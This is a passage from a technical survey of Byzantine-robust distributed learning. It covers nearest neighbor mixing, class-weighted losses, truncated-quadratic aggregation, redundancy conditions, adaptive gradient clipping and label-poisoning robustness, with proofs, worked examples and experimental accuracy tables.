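$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

The proof compares each honest worker's average with the honest mean $m_H$. V is the variance of the honest vectors.

1. An honest worker's group and the set of all honest workers both have n − f members. If k Byzantine workers are in the group, then exactly k honest workers are missing from it, and k is at most f. The difference between $y_i$ and $m_H$ therefore comes from at most 2f vectors.
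2. Every Byzantine vector in the group is at least as close to $x_i$ as every missing honest vector, since the server would otherwise have chosen the honest one. The distances between honest vectors thus limit how far a false vector can pull the average:
$$\|y_i - m_H\|^2 \le \frac{4f}{n-f} \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in H} \|x_j - x_i\|^2.$$
3. Averaged over all pairs of honest workers, the squared distance between their vectors is 2V. The average squared distance of the honest workers' $y_i$ from $m_H$ is therefore at most 8fV/(n − f).
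4. This average distance has two parts: the variance V′ of the honest workers' $y_i$, and the squared distance s² between their mean and $m_H$. Their sum, V′ + s², is at most 8fV/(n − f).
5. The robust rule's result is at most $\sqrt{\kappa V'}$ away from the mean of the honest $y_i$, which is itself s away from $m_H$. The squared total error is at most
$$\left(\sqrt{\kappa V'} + s\right)^2 \le (\kappa + 1)(V' + s^2) \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)V.$$

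When few workers are Byzantine, mixing therefore brings the honest vectors closer together and moves their mean only slightly. In the example with −6, mixing reduces the honest variance from 12.5 to 3.5, but it also causes a large shift in the honest mean, from 3 to 1.125, because one worker in five is Byzantine.

These steps are all deterministic, so the limit holds for any vectors and in every round. The Byzantine workers' own averages can be arbitrary, but they are still only f of the n averages. The lemma therefore applies whenever fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine.

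In nearest neighbor mixing, the server compares every pair of vectors, which takes on the order of dn² operations for n workers and a model with d parameters. Seventeen workers make 136 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. Krum's operation count grows at the same rate, but the coordinate-wise median needs only on the order of dn operations. Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate neighbor searches to save time. Erbani and colleagues consider comparing every pair too computationally demanding for large-scale training.

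### How strong the guarantee is

With mixing, the coefficients of Krum and the two medians shrink in proportion to f/n instead of staying above a fixed value. For 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, the limit on κ falls from 4.2 to 0.84 for the medians and from 6.1 to 1.2 for Krum. Bucketing with the best group size gave the medians a similar limit of about 0.7, but that limit holds only on average over shuffles.

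The error floor is then of order (f/n)G², the same order as the lower bound for all algorithms. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the method optimal, but this ignores constant factors. For 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, the smallest possible κ is 0.02, and the medians' limit with mixing is still about 40 times higher.

For the trimmed mean, the lemma gives no reason to mix. This rule already reaches the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f). With mixing, the lemma gives a coefficient of 8f/(n − 2f), which makes the guaranteed floor eight times as high.

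The breakdown point suffers too. Training has a guarantee only while κB² is below 1, so the trimmed mean with mixing has one only for

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + 8B^2}.$$

For B² = 1, this is one tenth, while the best possible breakdown point, which Allouah and colleagues derived later, is one third. For the medians with mixing, the guarantee holds only up to about 2% Byzantine workers.

More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that the lemma improves on a rule's own coefficient only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which never exceeds 1/9. Above that threshold, mixing may still help, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

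### Handwritten digits with four Byzantine workers

In practice, mixing helped well beyond that threshold. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The workers' data differed greatly (Dirichlet α = 0.1), and training used momentum and batches of 25 images for 800 rounds. The Byzantine workers used five attacks: mimic, label flipping, sign flipping, "a little is enough," and "fall of empires," which sends a negative multiple of the honest mean. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy.

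For each combination, the table gives the accuracy under the worst of the five attacks, in percent:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

Every rule's worst-case accuracy was highest with mixing. Under sign flipping, mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27.45% to 84.78%, although the lemma predicts no benefit for that rule. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing the average case instead of the worst case might explain the gain.

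For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, mixing was also the best choice under each attack separately. The geometric median was different, with mixing ahead under only one of the five:

| Attack | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 92.01 | 39.83 | 81.26 |
| Fall of empires | 65.61 | 44.73 | 75.27 |
| Label flipping | 93.94 | 96.22 | 94.23 |
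| Sign flipping | 57.86 | 91.30 | 86.33 |
| Mimic | 96.85 | 97.68 | 97.17 |

The differences under label flipping and mimic are smaller than the variation between the five runs. In the other two cases where nearest neighbor mixing does worse, it trails by more, 11 points behind the plain geometric median and five behind bucketing. An operator who knew which attack to expect could therefore do better without mixing, but attackers choose the attack, so the worst case matters more.

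Even the best combination, mixing with the trimmed mean, was 19 points less accurate than training without Byzantine workers. The gap may be larger in practice, because these figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, and a real server might not stop at the peak.

On CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues tested only moderate and low heterogeneity (α = 1 and 10), because the task is harder. When two of the 17 workers were Byzantine and used the "a little is enough" attack, the medians with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy at α = 1, no better than guessing. Krum with bucketing did better, but it was less accurate and much less stable than any rule with mixing. At α = 10, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10% and the geometric median with bucketing barely reached 30%, while every rule improved considerably with mixing.

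Label flipping was a much weaker attack. Every combination learned the task, and mixing mainly made training faster. At α = 10, training with mixing was almost as fast as training without Byzantine workers.

### Choosing the number of neighbors

The server needs a value for f to know how many vectors to average. Suppose two of ten workers are Byzantine and send 1,000, but the server sets f to 1. It then averages groups of nine, and every group contains at least one false value. If the honest workers send four +1s and four −1s, the average for each honest worker is about 111, and no later rule can correct the error.

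Overestimating f makes mixing less useful. When five honest workers send −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, the plain median is −1, although the mean is −0.2. If the server sets f = 1, it averages groups of four, and the median becomes −0.5. If it sets f = 2, it averages groups of three. Each −1 is then averaged only with the other two, so the median is −1 again.

### Weighting the loss by class

Mixing is meant to average out the differences between honest gradients after the workers compute them. The weighted loss of Erbani and colleagues (2025) instead changes what the workers compute, so that their gradients agree from the start. It addresses one kind of heterogeneity, in which workers hold different proportions of each class but the examples within a class come from the same distribution for every worker.

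A worker's gradient is a weighted average of its gradients for each class, and the weights are the classes' shares of its data. The server sends all workers a common target distribution q. Worker i then multiplies the loss of each example of class c by

$$\frac{q_c}{p_{i,c}},$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the share of class c in its own data. Suppose a worker's images are one sixth dogs, one sixth flowers and two thirds frogs, and the target gives each class one third. The worker multiplies the losses of dogs and flowers by 2 and those of frogs by 1/2. With enough examples of every class, all honest workers then send almost the same gradient. If q matches the overall shares of the classes, the best model stays the same.

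This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it relies on an extra assumption about the honest data. If a disease looks different in children than in veterans, reweighting the diagnoses won't align the two hospitals' gradients.

Weights also can't make up for classes that are missing from a worker's data. If each of ten workers holds examples of only one digit and the target distribution is uniform, every worker multiplies all its losses by one tenth. The gradients become shorter, but they differ just as much relative to their length.

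The tests of bucketing by Erbani and colleagues, with 17 workers, also covered mixing and the weighted loss. At the highest heterogeneity (α = 0.3), the average accuracies in percent were:

| Defense added to the rule | MNIST, f = 4 | MNIST, f = 8 | CIFAR-10, f = 4 | CIFAR-10, f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 17.3 | 36.7 | 12.0 |
| Bucketing | 89.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 12.0 |
| Mixing | 91.5 | 35.2 | 48.7 | 22.5 |
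| Weighted loss | 93.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 20.3 |
| Weighted loss and mixing | 93.4 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 34.2 |

These tests by a different group confirm that mixing beats bucketing. They also show that the two newer ideas, mixing and the weighted loss, work well together. This makes sense because the weighted loss reduces the differences between classes, and mixing can average out some of the differences that remain.

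The weighted loss was not always better than mixing. On Purchase100, the shopping records in 100 classes, it reached 63.2% with two Byzantine workers, while mixing reached 69.6%. This may be because a worker is more likely to lack some classes when there are 100 than when there are ten. With six Byzantine workers, the weighted loss did better, reaching 43.6% compared with 28.9% for mixing.

The method needs no estimate of f, but the server needs a trustworthy target. The overall class shares may be available from other sources, such as national statistics on a disease. Otherwise the server has to rely on the workers' reports, which Byzantine workers can falsify. The most damaging false report is for all of them to claim that they hold only the rarest class. Erbani and colleagues tested the method against this attack, with the server taking the geometric median of the reported distributions.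 With four Byzantine workers, the result for mixing with the weighted loss fell by at most two points on the two image sets in the table. With eight, it fell from 64.6 to 48.7% on MNIST and from 34.2 to 21.3% on CIFAR-10, where mixing with the ordinary loss did slightly better.

### Ignoring distant vectors

Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the aggregation rule itself. Their truncated-quadratic rule looks for the point v that minimizes

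$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(\|x_i - v\|^2, \tau^2\right).$$

A vector within the radius τ pulls on v as it would in an ordinary mean. A vector beyond it contributes a constant and doesn't pull at all. The server starts from a guess and repeats

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\,\|x_i - v\| \le \tau} (x_i - v).$$

Centered clipping is similar but shortens distant vectors instead of dropping them, so each false vector still has a limited influence. Wang and colleagues argue that this influence biases every round and that the biases accumulate.

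They prove that the new rule's κ is at most

$$\frac{4\delta}{1 - 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{f}{n},$$

for any f below n/2. This is 0.11 for two Byzantine workers among 100, much lower than the limit for the medians with mixing, but still five times the smallest possible value. They prove the same limit for centered clipping with a suitable radius, so the theory doesn't explain why the new rule should do better.

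The radius is the weak point. The proof sets

$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\|v - m_H\|^2 + V\right),$$

which depends on the honest mean and variance, and the server knows neither. In the five-worker example with 0, 1, 2, 9 and −10, a server that did know them and started from the median of 1 would use a radius of 8.1. It would keep the honest 9, drop the −10, move to 2.6 and then 2.92, and approach the honest mean of 3.

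In practice, the server estimates the mean with the coordinate-wise median and the spread with the median distance from that median. In the example, the estimated mean and variance are both 1, so the radius is only 2. The server then ignores the 9 along with the −10, and its estimate stays at 1. When a minority of honest workers differs greatly from the rest, a median-based estimate can miss most of the variance. On MNIST, however, Wang and colleagues found that the estimated radius worked about as well as the true one.

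In their comparison with other rules, the lowest accuracies across the six attacks, in percent, include:

| Rule | MNIST, f = 5 | MNIST, f = 7 | CIFAR-10, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.6 | 65.0 | 39.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9 | 31.7 | 46.8 |
| Geometric median | 21.6 | 9.5 | 53.3 |
| Huber loss | 9.8 | 9.8 | 42.2 |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0 | 91.5 | 68.2 |

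The MNIST experiments used 20 workers, with half of the data sorted by digit, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used 25, with 40% sorted. The new rule had by far the best worst case. (Worst cases here are the lowest of the individual results, because a few of the paper's worst-case figures don't match those results.) Under attacks that send inconspicuous vectors, the rule did slightly worse than the Huber loss, which is closely related to centered clipping. With seven Byzantine workers on MNIST, for example, it reached 91.5% under "a little is enough," and the Huber loss reached 94.3%.

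None of the other rules in this table used mixing, so the table doesn't show whether the new rule is better than mixing. Wang and colleagues made that comparison only on MNIST and with one attack, in which the Byzantine workers sent a large multiple of the honest mean. With half of the data sorted, rules with mixing stayed accurate even when nine of the 20 workers were Byzantine, but the new rule was more accurate throughout. With 30% Byzantine workers, mixing helped when up to 60% of the data was sorted, but the rules with mixing failed above 80%. The new rule again did best at every level. With six Byzantine workers, the false vectors were seven times as long as the honest mean, which suits a rule that ignores distant vectors. The mimic and "a little is enough" attacks would be a harder test.

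The rule also needs a value for f. Underestimating it can make training diverge, so Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that almost half of the workers are Byzantine. In their tests, this barely lowered the rule's accuracy, whereas the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks with the same assumption. But a higher assumed f shrinks the radius. A server already at the honest mean ignores honest vectors more than two standard deviations away at a Byzantine fraction of one fifth, and more than about one standard deviation away near one half. A server that assumes a high f may therefore leave out more honest vectors when the honest workers' data differ more.

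## Conditions under which the error can shrink or vanish

Better aggregation lowers the error floor but can't remove it, because the impossibility proof covers every algorithm. Reducing the error further requires dropping one of the proof's premises. The honest workers' losses may be easier than the worst case, the attackers may be unable to send arbitrary messages, or the server may have trustworthy data. The workers can also stop aiming for a single model that minimizes the honest workers' loss.

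### One model that suits every honest worker

Robust gradient descent has an error floor of κG²/(1 − κB²), which is zero if G = 0 and κB² is below 1. The honest workers may then hold very different data, but every stationary point of the honest loss must also be a stationary point of each honest worker's own loss.

Suppose two of ten workers are Byzantine. Four honest workers have the loss θ²/2 and the other four have 3θ²/2, so their gradients are θ and 3θ. All eight losses are lowest at θ = 0, and the gradients give G = 0 and B² = 1/4. Whatever the Byzantine workers send, the trimmed mean lies between 5θ/3 and 7θ/3. With a learning rate of 1/2, each round reduces the model's distance from 0 to at most a sixth of its previous value, so the error vanishes.

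Karimireddy and colleagues explain that attacks stand out more as training goes on, because the honest gradients get closer together. At θ = 1, the honest gradients in the example are 1 and 3, and a false value can do some harm without looking unusual. At θ = 0.001, they are 0.001 and 0.003, so only a tiny false value can pass for an honest one. The server benefits from this only if its rule's error shrinks along with the differences between honest gradients, which is not the case for centered clipping with a fixed radius.

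Karimireddy and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind for workers with different data. It covers rules whose expected squared error is at most cf/n times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, where c is a constant that depends on the rule. If G = 0 and

$$B^2 < \frac{n}{60\,c\,f},$$

then the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds with momentum, is at most of order

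$$\frac{1}{1 - 60cB^2f/n}\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta_0}{T}\left(\frac{cf}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\right)} + \frac{M\Delta_0}{T}\right).$$

Both terms fall to zero as T grows. The condition on B is strict, requiring B² to be below 0.083 when c = 1 and two of ten workers are Byzantine. Most of this strictness comes from the proof, since the later condition κB² < 1 allows any B² below 3 for the trimmed mean.

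Some limit on B is still necessary. Suppose workers 1 and 2 have the loss (θ − z)²/2, workers 9 and 10 have θ²/2, and workers 3 to 8 have a loss of zero at every θ. All eight honest losses are lowest at z if workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine, and at 0 if workers 1 and 2 are. G is zero in both cases, but the server can't tell them apart, and z can be arbitrarily large. Here B² is 3, the value at which two Byzantine workers among ten reach the breakdown point.

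### Whether large networks meet the condition

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models with enough parameters satisfy the condition, as do most realistic settings. They support the claim about realistic settings by citing a 2019 paper on training without Byzantine workers. A network that can fit every honest worker's data has a shared minimum, but G = 0 requires more than a shared minimum.

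When all the weights and biases of a digit classifier with a hidden layer are zero, it gives each digit a probability of 1/10 for every image. Suppose ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit, in equal numbers. The gradients for the weights are all zero. Each worker's gradient for the output biases has a squared length of 0.9, but the ten gradients sum to zero. The model is therefore a stationary point of the honest loss but not of any worker's own loss, so G² is at least 0.9 regardless of how many hidden units the network has.

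Training may never come near that point, and the convergence proof needs the inequality to hold only at the models reached during training. The example therefore doesn't rule out exact convergence, but it shows that counting parameters isn't enough to prove G = 0.

Large language models are a harder case than digit classifiers. Developers usually train them on so much text that most passages appear only once or a few times, and the loss stays well above zero. Workers with different text may therefore still compute different gradients at the end of training. Contradictory data cause the same problem for a model of any size, because no model can fit both labels when two hospitals label the same scan differently.

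Experiments with Byzantine workers haven't settled the question, because slow convergence could also explain the accuracy gap that Ruan and colleagues found.

### Enough workers to determine the answer

The example with flat losses fails because workers 3 to 8 provide no information about the minimum. A condition called 2f-redundancy excludes such cases. It requires that for every group S of n − f workers, and every smaller group Ŝ within it that has at least n − 2f workers,

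$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in \hat S} L_i(\theta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta).$$

Here arg min is the set of all models with the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Nirupam Gupta and Nitin Vaidya that a deterministic algorithm can find the exact honest minimum if and only if this condition holds. The condition uses n − 2f because any n − f workers that the server trusts may include f Byzantine ones, so the other n − 2f must be enough to determine the answer.

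The condition also implies a shared minimum. If the losses are differentiable, adding a worker to a group leaves the group's minimum unchanged only if that worker's gradient is zero at that minimum.

For convex losses, G = 0 and B² < (n − 2f)/f guarantee redundancy among the honest workers. Suppose the gradients of n − 2f honest workers sum to zero at some model. The average honest gradient g then comes entirely from the other f honest workers, so the variance of the honest gradients is at least (n − 2f)/f times ‖g‖². But the variance can be at most B²‖g‖², so g must be zero. Any minimum for the n − 2f workers is therefore a minimum for all the honest workers.

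### A regression with four hospitals

Suppose four hospitals, one of them Byzantine, want to estimate how strongly patients respond to a drug. The model is response = θ × dose. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 honestly report doses of 1, 2 and 3 and responses of 2, 4 and 6, so θ is 2. Hospital 4 falsely reports a response of 5 to a dose of 1.

The server can compute the least-squares estimate for each group of three hospitals and compare it with the estimates for the pairs within that group:

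| Hospitals | Estimate for the group | Estimates for its pairs | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2, 3.5, 2.6 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.27 | 2, 3.5, 2.3 | 1.23 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2.21 | 2, 2.6, 2.3 | 0.39 |

The server chooses the group with the smallest difference and gets exactly 2. But if hospitals 2 and 3 had given no drug and seen no response, their data would fit every value of θ, and the server could not choose between hospital 1's answer of 2 and hospital 4's answer of 5.

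Real measurements contain noise, so redundancy rarely holds exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore define (2f, ε)-redundancy, which allows the minima of S and Ŝ to be up to ε apart. If hospital 1 had measured 2.1 instead of 2, the estimate would be 2.007 for the three honest hospitals and 2.02 for hospitals 1 and 2, so ε would be about 0.013 for the honest group.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, but the procedure in the example guarantees at most 2ε. The proof is short:

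1. The honest group's minimum differs by at most ε from that of any n − 2f of its members. The server chooses the group with the smallest such difference, so the same is true of the chosen group.
2. The chosen group and the honest group have at least n − 2f workers in common.
3. The minimum for these common workers is within ε of the server's answer and within ε of the honest minimum, so the two are at most 2ε apart.

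The procedure is impractical for large systems. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the server would have to minimize the loss for 53,130 groups of 20 and about 3.3 million groups of 15. The server would also need every worker's complete loss function.

### Redundancy with gradient descent

Liu and colleagues also analyze gradient descent with two cheaper rules. Comparative gradient elimination drops the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Suppose each honest worker's loss is M-smooth and the honest loss is strongly convex with constant μ. With suitably decreasing learning rates, the model's eventual distance from the honest minimum is then at most

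$$\frac{4Mf}{\alpha\mu}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{f}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2M}{\mu}\right),$$

provided that α is positive. This requires fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine, even when M = μ. With M = μ and two Byzantine workers among ten, the limit is 20ε, ten times that of the impractical procedure.

For the trimmed mean, they assume that any two honest gradients differ by at most λ times the length of the longer one. For a model with d parameters, the eventual distance is at most

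$$\frac{2n\sqrt{d}\,M\lambda}{\mu - \sqrt{d}\,M\lambda}\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{provided that } \lambda < \frac{\mu}{M\sqrt{d}}.$$

With a million parameters, this condition requires λ to be below 0.001, so the honest gradients must be almost identical. Because μ is never larger than M, λ must always be below 1. So if one honest worker's gradient is zero at some model, every other honest worker's gradient must be zero there too. The condition therefore almost requires the shared minimum that redundancy describes.

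The experiments tested gradient elimination and the trimmed mean on a regression with two parameters and six workers, one of them Byzantine. The noise in the data gave ε = 0.089. When the Byzantine worker reversed its gradient, the final model was 0.024 from the honest minimum with gradient elimination and 0.017 with the trimmed mean. When it sent large random vectors, both distances were below 0.002. These errors are all well below ε, but the theory doesn't explain them. With the reported M = 2 and μ = 0.712, α is about −0.10, so the guarantee for gradient elimination doesn't apply. The errors are probably small because the attacks were simple and the problem was easy.

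Redundancy is most realistic when an engineer can design it into the system, for example by having several sensors observe the same object so that any n − 2f of them can locate it. Liu and colleagues call exact recovery extremely difficult, if not impossible, for machine learning on data from different sources.

### Clipping when training starts well

Gradient elimination drops the longest vectors. Adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, shortens them instead. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, introduced it as a step before aggregation. The server sorts the n vectors by length and computes

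$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor.$$

The server shortens the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest, without changing their directions. With two Byzantine workers among ten, it shortens three. This step adds little computation because the server only has to sort n lengths.

The clipping threshold must depend on the vectors received. With a fixed threshold C, no rule has a finite robustness coefficient κ. If all honest workers sent the same vector of length 2C, the server would halve it, even though the honest vectors had no variance. ARC keeps κ finite but can increase it by 2f/(n − 2f), which at most triples it.

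ARC also keeps the aggregate no longer than the longest honest vector, which the standard rules do not guarantee. More than f vectors are at least as long as the clipping threshold, so at least one of them is honest, and after clipping no vector is longer than the longest honest one. Without clipping, if two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a Byzantine worker sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is longer than both honest vectors.

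This limits how far attackers can drive the model. Each step is at most γ times as long as the longest honest gradient, where γ is the learning rate. If every honest loss is M-smooth, the longest honest gradient can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1 + γM per round. Allouah and colleagues make γ inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so the total growth is limited too. If no honest gradient is longer than ζ at the start, none ever exceeds

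$$\rho = \zeta\, e^{M\Delta_0/(\kappa G^2)}.$$

The variance of the honest gradients is then at most G² + B²ρ² throughout training, and the average squared gradient after enough rounds is at most 5κ(G² + B²ρ²).

This limit is finite for any Byzantine minority, whereas the general lower bound grows to infinity as f/n approaches 1/(2 + B²). Close enough to that breakdown point, the limit is therefore smaller than the lower bound. The two results are compatible because the lower bound relies on losses whose minima are very far apart. Such losses have very large gradients at the starting model, so a small ζ excludes them.

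The improvement is narrow because the theorem applies only if f/n is within one part in 640 of the breakdown point, and usually it must be much closer. For B² = 3, the theorem would require more than 1,100 workers, with almost exactly a fifth of them Byzantine.

A more serious weakness is that the guarantee doesn't show that training made any progress. Near the breakdown point, κB² is about 1 or more, so the limit is at least about 5ρ². The honest gradient at the starting model has norm at most ζ, which is less than ρ. A server that returned the starting model without any training would therefore satisfy the same limit. The theorem does show that clipping stops attackers from making the model arbitrarily bad, but the evidence that clipping improves accuracy comes from experiments.

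### What adaptive clipping achieved in experiments

Allouah and colleagues trained models on MNIST with ten honest workers and up to seven Byzantine ones. They used nearest neighbor mixing in every run and recorded accuracy under the worst of five attacks. In the most heterogeneous setting, a single Byzantine worker reduced accuracy to about 15% without clipping, while accuracy with ARC stayed above 85%. With Dirichlet α = 0.1, accuracy with the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed below 65% without ARC and reached almost 98% with it.

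When the workers' data were more similar (α = 0.5), ARC made little difference with up to three Byzantine workers, but with seven it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

On CIFAR-10, with one Byzantine worker among 17, the worst-case accuracies in percent were:

| Rule, with mixing | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
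| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Multi-Krum is the variant of Krum that averages several selected vectors. Training without Byzantine workers reached 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075, so ARC closed most, but not all, of the gap.

These gains are far larger than the theory predicts and occur well outside the narrow range that the theorem covers. Allouah and colleagues attribute them to good starting models. To test this, they multiplied the usual starting parameters by factors from 1 to 5, with one Byzantine worker. ARC's advantage shrank noticeably once the factor reached 4, and at 5 accuracy was about 10% with or without clipping. But ordinary training without any Byzantine workers also failed at 5. The test therefore shows that ARC needs a starting model from which training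 can succeed, but not that short honest gradients at the start cause the benefit.

Static clipping, with a fixed threshold of 2, worked well against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping in tests with three Byzantine workers and the most heterogeneous MNIST data.

### Attackers who can only change labels

Restricting what Byzantine workers can send can also limit the damage. In a label poisoning attack, they follow the training procedure exactly, but some or all of their labels are wrong. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* gives the example of a secure email system in which hackers can mark spam as legitimate but can't change the software that computes the gradients.

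The argument for plain averaging compares A, the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest gradient, with ξ, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest gradient. Averaging gives the poisoned workers a total weight of f/n, so they shift the mean by at most (f/n)A. With full gradients, the earlier derivation gives an error floor of (f/n)²A² for the squared gradient.

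For Byzantine workers in general, A can be infinite. Wrong labels limit it. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, each example contributes to the gradient for class c its input times

$$p_c - 1 \text{ if its label is } c, \qquad p_c \text{ otherwise},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class c. This factor always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the label. A false label can therefore reverse the direction of the contribution but can't make it arbitrarily long. With K classes and nonnegative inputs, such as pixel values, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input of any worker.

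If each honest worker holds a different class, ξ is also of the order of that length, so A is at most of the same order as ξ. The proof covers only softmax regression, but the researchers also measured both distances while training neural networks and found that A stayed bounded and was close to ξ when each worker held one class.

They also proved a lower bound. Without knowing which workers are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee an average squared gradient below

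$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2).$$

If A is at most of order ξ, the plain mean's error floor matches this bound up to a constant factor, whatever fraction of the workers is poisoned. Centered clipping has a guaranteed floor of order (f/n)ξ², which is larger than the mean's when few workers are poisoned. The trimmed mean's guarantee weakens as f/n approaches 1/2. The 2024 conference version gives explicit constants, including a floor of 10(f/n)²A² for the mean.

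In the ten-worker example from the impossibility proof, two workers report a loss lowest at z and eight report one lowest at 0. Training ends at z/5 with the plain mean and at 0 with the trimmed mean. At those points, the squared gradient of the honest workers' average loss is at most z²/25 and z²/16, respectively. The plain mean therefore has the smaller worst-case error, although neither rule is exact in both of the cases the proof considers.

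### Label poisoning in experiments

The researchers trained a small network on MNIST with ten workers, one of which changed digit b to 9 − b. They compared the mean with four defenses, including LFighter, which groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. The accuracies, in percent, include:

| Dirichlet α | Labels flipped | Mean | Centered clipping | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
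|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 |

When the poisoned worker flipped all its labels, the mean did best only at α = 0.01, the most heterogeneous setting. At α = 0.1, which other researchers call extreme, LFighter was 11 points more accurate than the mean. The mean did best at α = 0.1 when the worker flipped 40% of its labels or fewer. An operator who chose the mean because the data looked heterogeneous could therefore be using the wrong method.

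The trimmed mean did worse than the mean mainly because it discarded honest data. In the last row, with α = 0.01 and no wrong labels, it was already 14.5 points behind, slightly more than when every label was wrong.

Test accuracy is also a slightly different measure from the honest loss used in the theory. The honest loss excludes all the poisoned worker's data, but the test images include every digit. When the poisoned worker flips only some of its labels, its correctly labeled data can still improve test accuracy, and a rule that ignores that worker loses this benefit.

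Plain averaging is safe only if malicious workers can corrupt only the labels. A worker that also invents inputs could do more damage, even if it computes its gradients correctly, unless the server can enforce a limit on the size of those inputs.

### Trustworthy data at the server

A server with clean data can compare the workers' messages with an independent estimate. In the ten-worker example, suppose each worker's loss is lowest at the average of the numbers it holds. The server only has to find out whether the honest average is 0 or z/4. With a random sample of the honest workers' data, it can choose between the two explanations by checking whether the sample average is above or below z/8.

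The sample doesn't have to be very large. If individual numbers have a standard deviation of z, the average of 256 of them has a standard error of z/16, and the server chooses wrongly about 2% of the time. When it chooses correctly, it gets the exact answer from the workers, which is more accurate than the average of its own sample.

However, the sample must represent all the honest workers, and more data from the wrong population doesn't help. The approach therefore requires knowing in advance which populations belong in the training data. In federated learning, it also requires some owners to share data that they joined the system to keep private.

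If the server has the entire training set, it can assign the data itself and overcome heterogeneity, as Karimireddy and colleagues note for cloud and volunteer computing. One simple method is to give each batch to 2f + 1 workers. At least f + 1 of them are honest and return the same gradient, so the server can accept the majority result and recover the exact honest average. However, with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, 11 workers would have to repeat each calculation, so the system would do only about 2.3 times as much useful work as a single worker.

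### A separate model for each group

The remaining assumption is that one model must serve the average honest worker. Karimireddy and colleagues mention methods that instead cluster workers with similar updates. Each cluster can train its own model.

In the ten-worker example, workers 1 and 2 would get a model at z and the other eight would get one at 0. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, both models are exactly right for their groups. If they are Byzantine, they affect only a model that no honest worker uses. The server therefore no longer needs to know whether workers 1 and 2 are honest.

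Training a separate model for each group gives up much of the benefit of training together. Workers 1 and 2 could learn only from their own combined data, a quarter of what the eight honest workers hold, so the variance from random sampling would be about four times as high. Sharing some parameters between the models would let the smaller group benefit from what children and adults have in common, but attackers in one group could then influence the other group's model through those parameters.

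Small groups are also easier to attack. Byzantine workers can join any group by imitating its data, so each group needs more honest workers than there are Byzantine workers in the whole system. With two Byzantine workers, a group of children's hospitals needs at least three honest members. A hospital whose patients are unlike any other hospital's would have to train alone.
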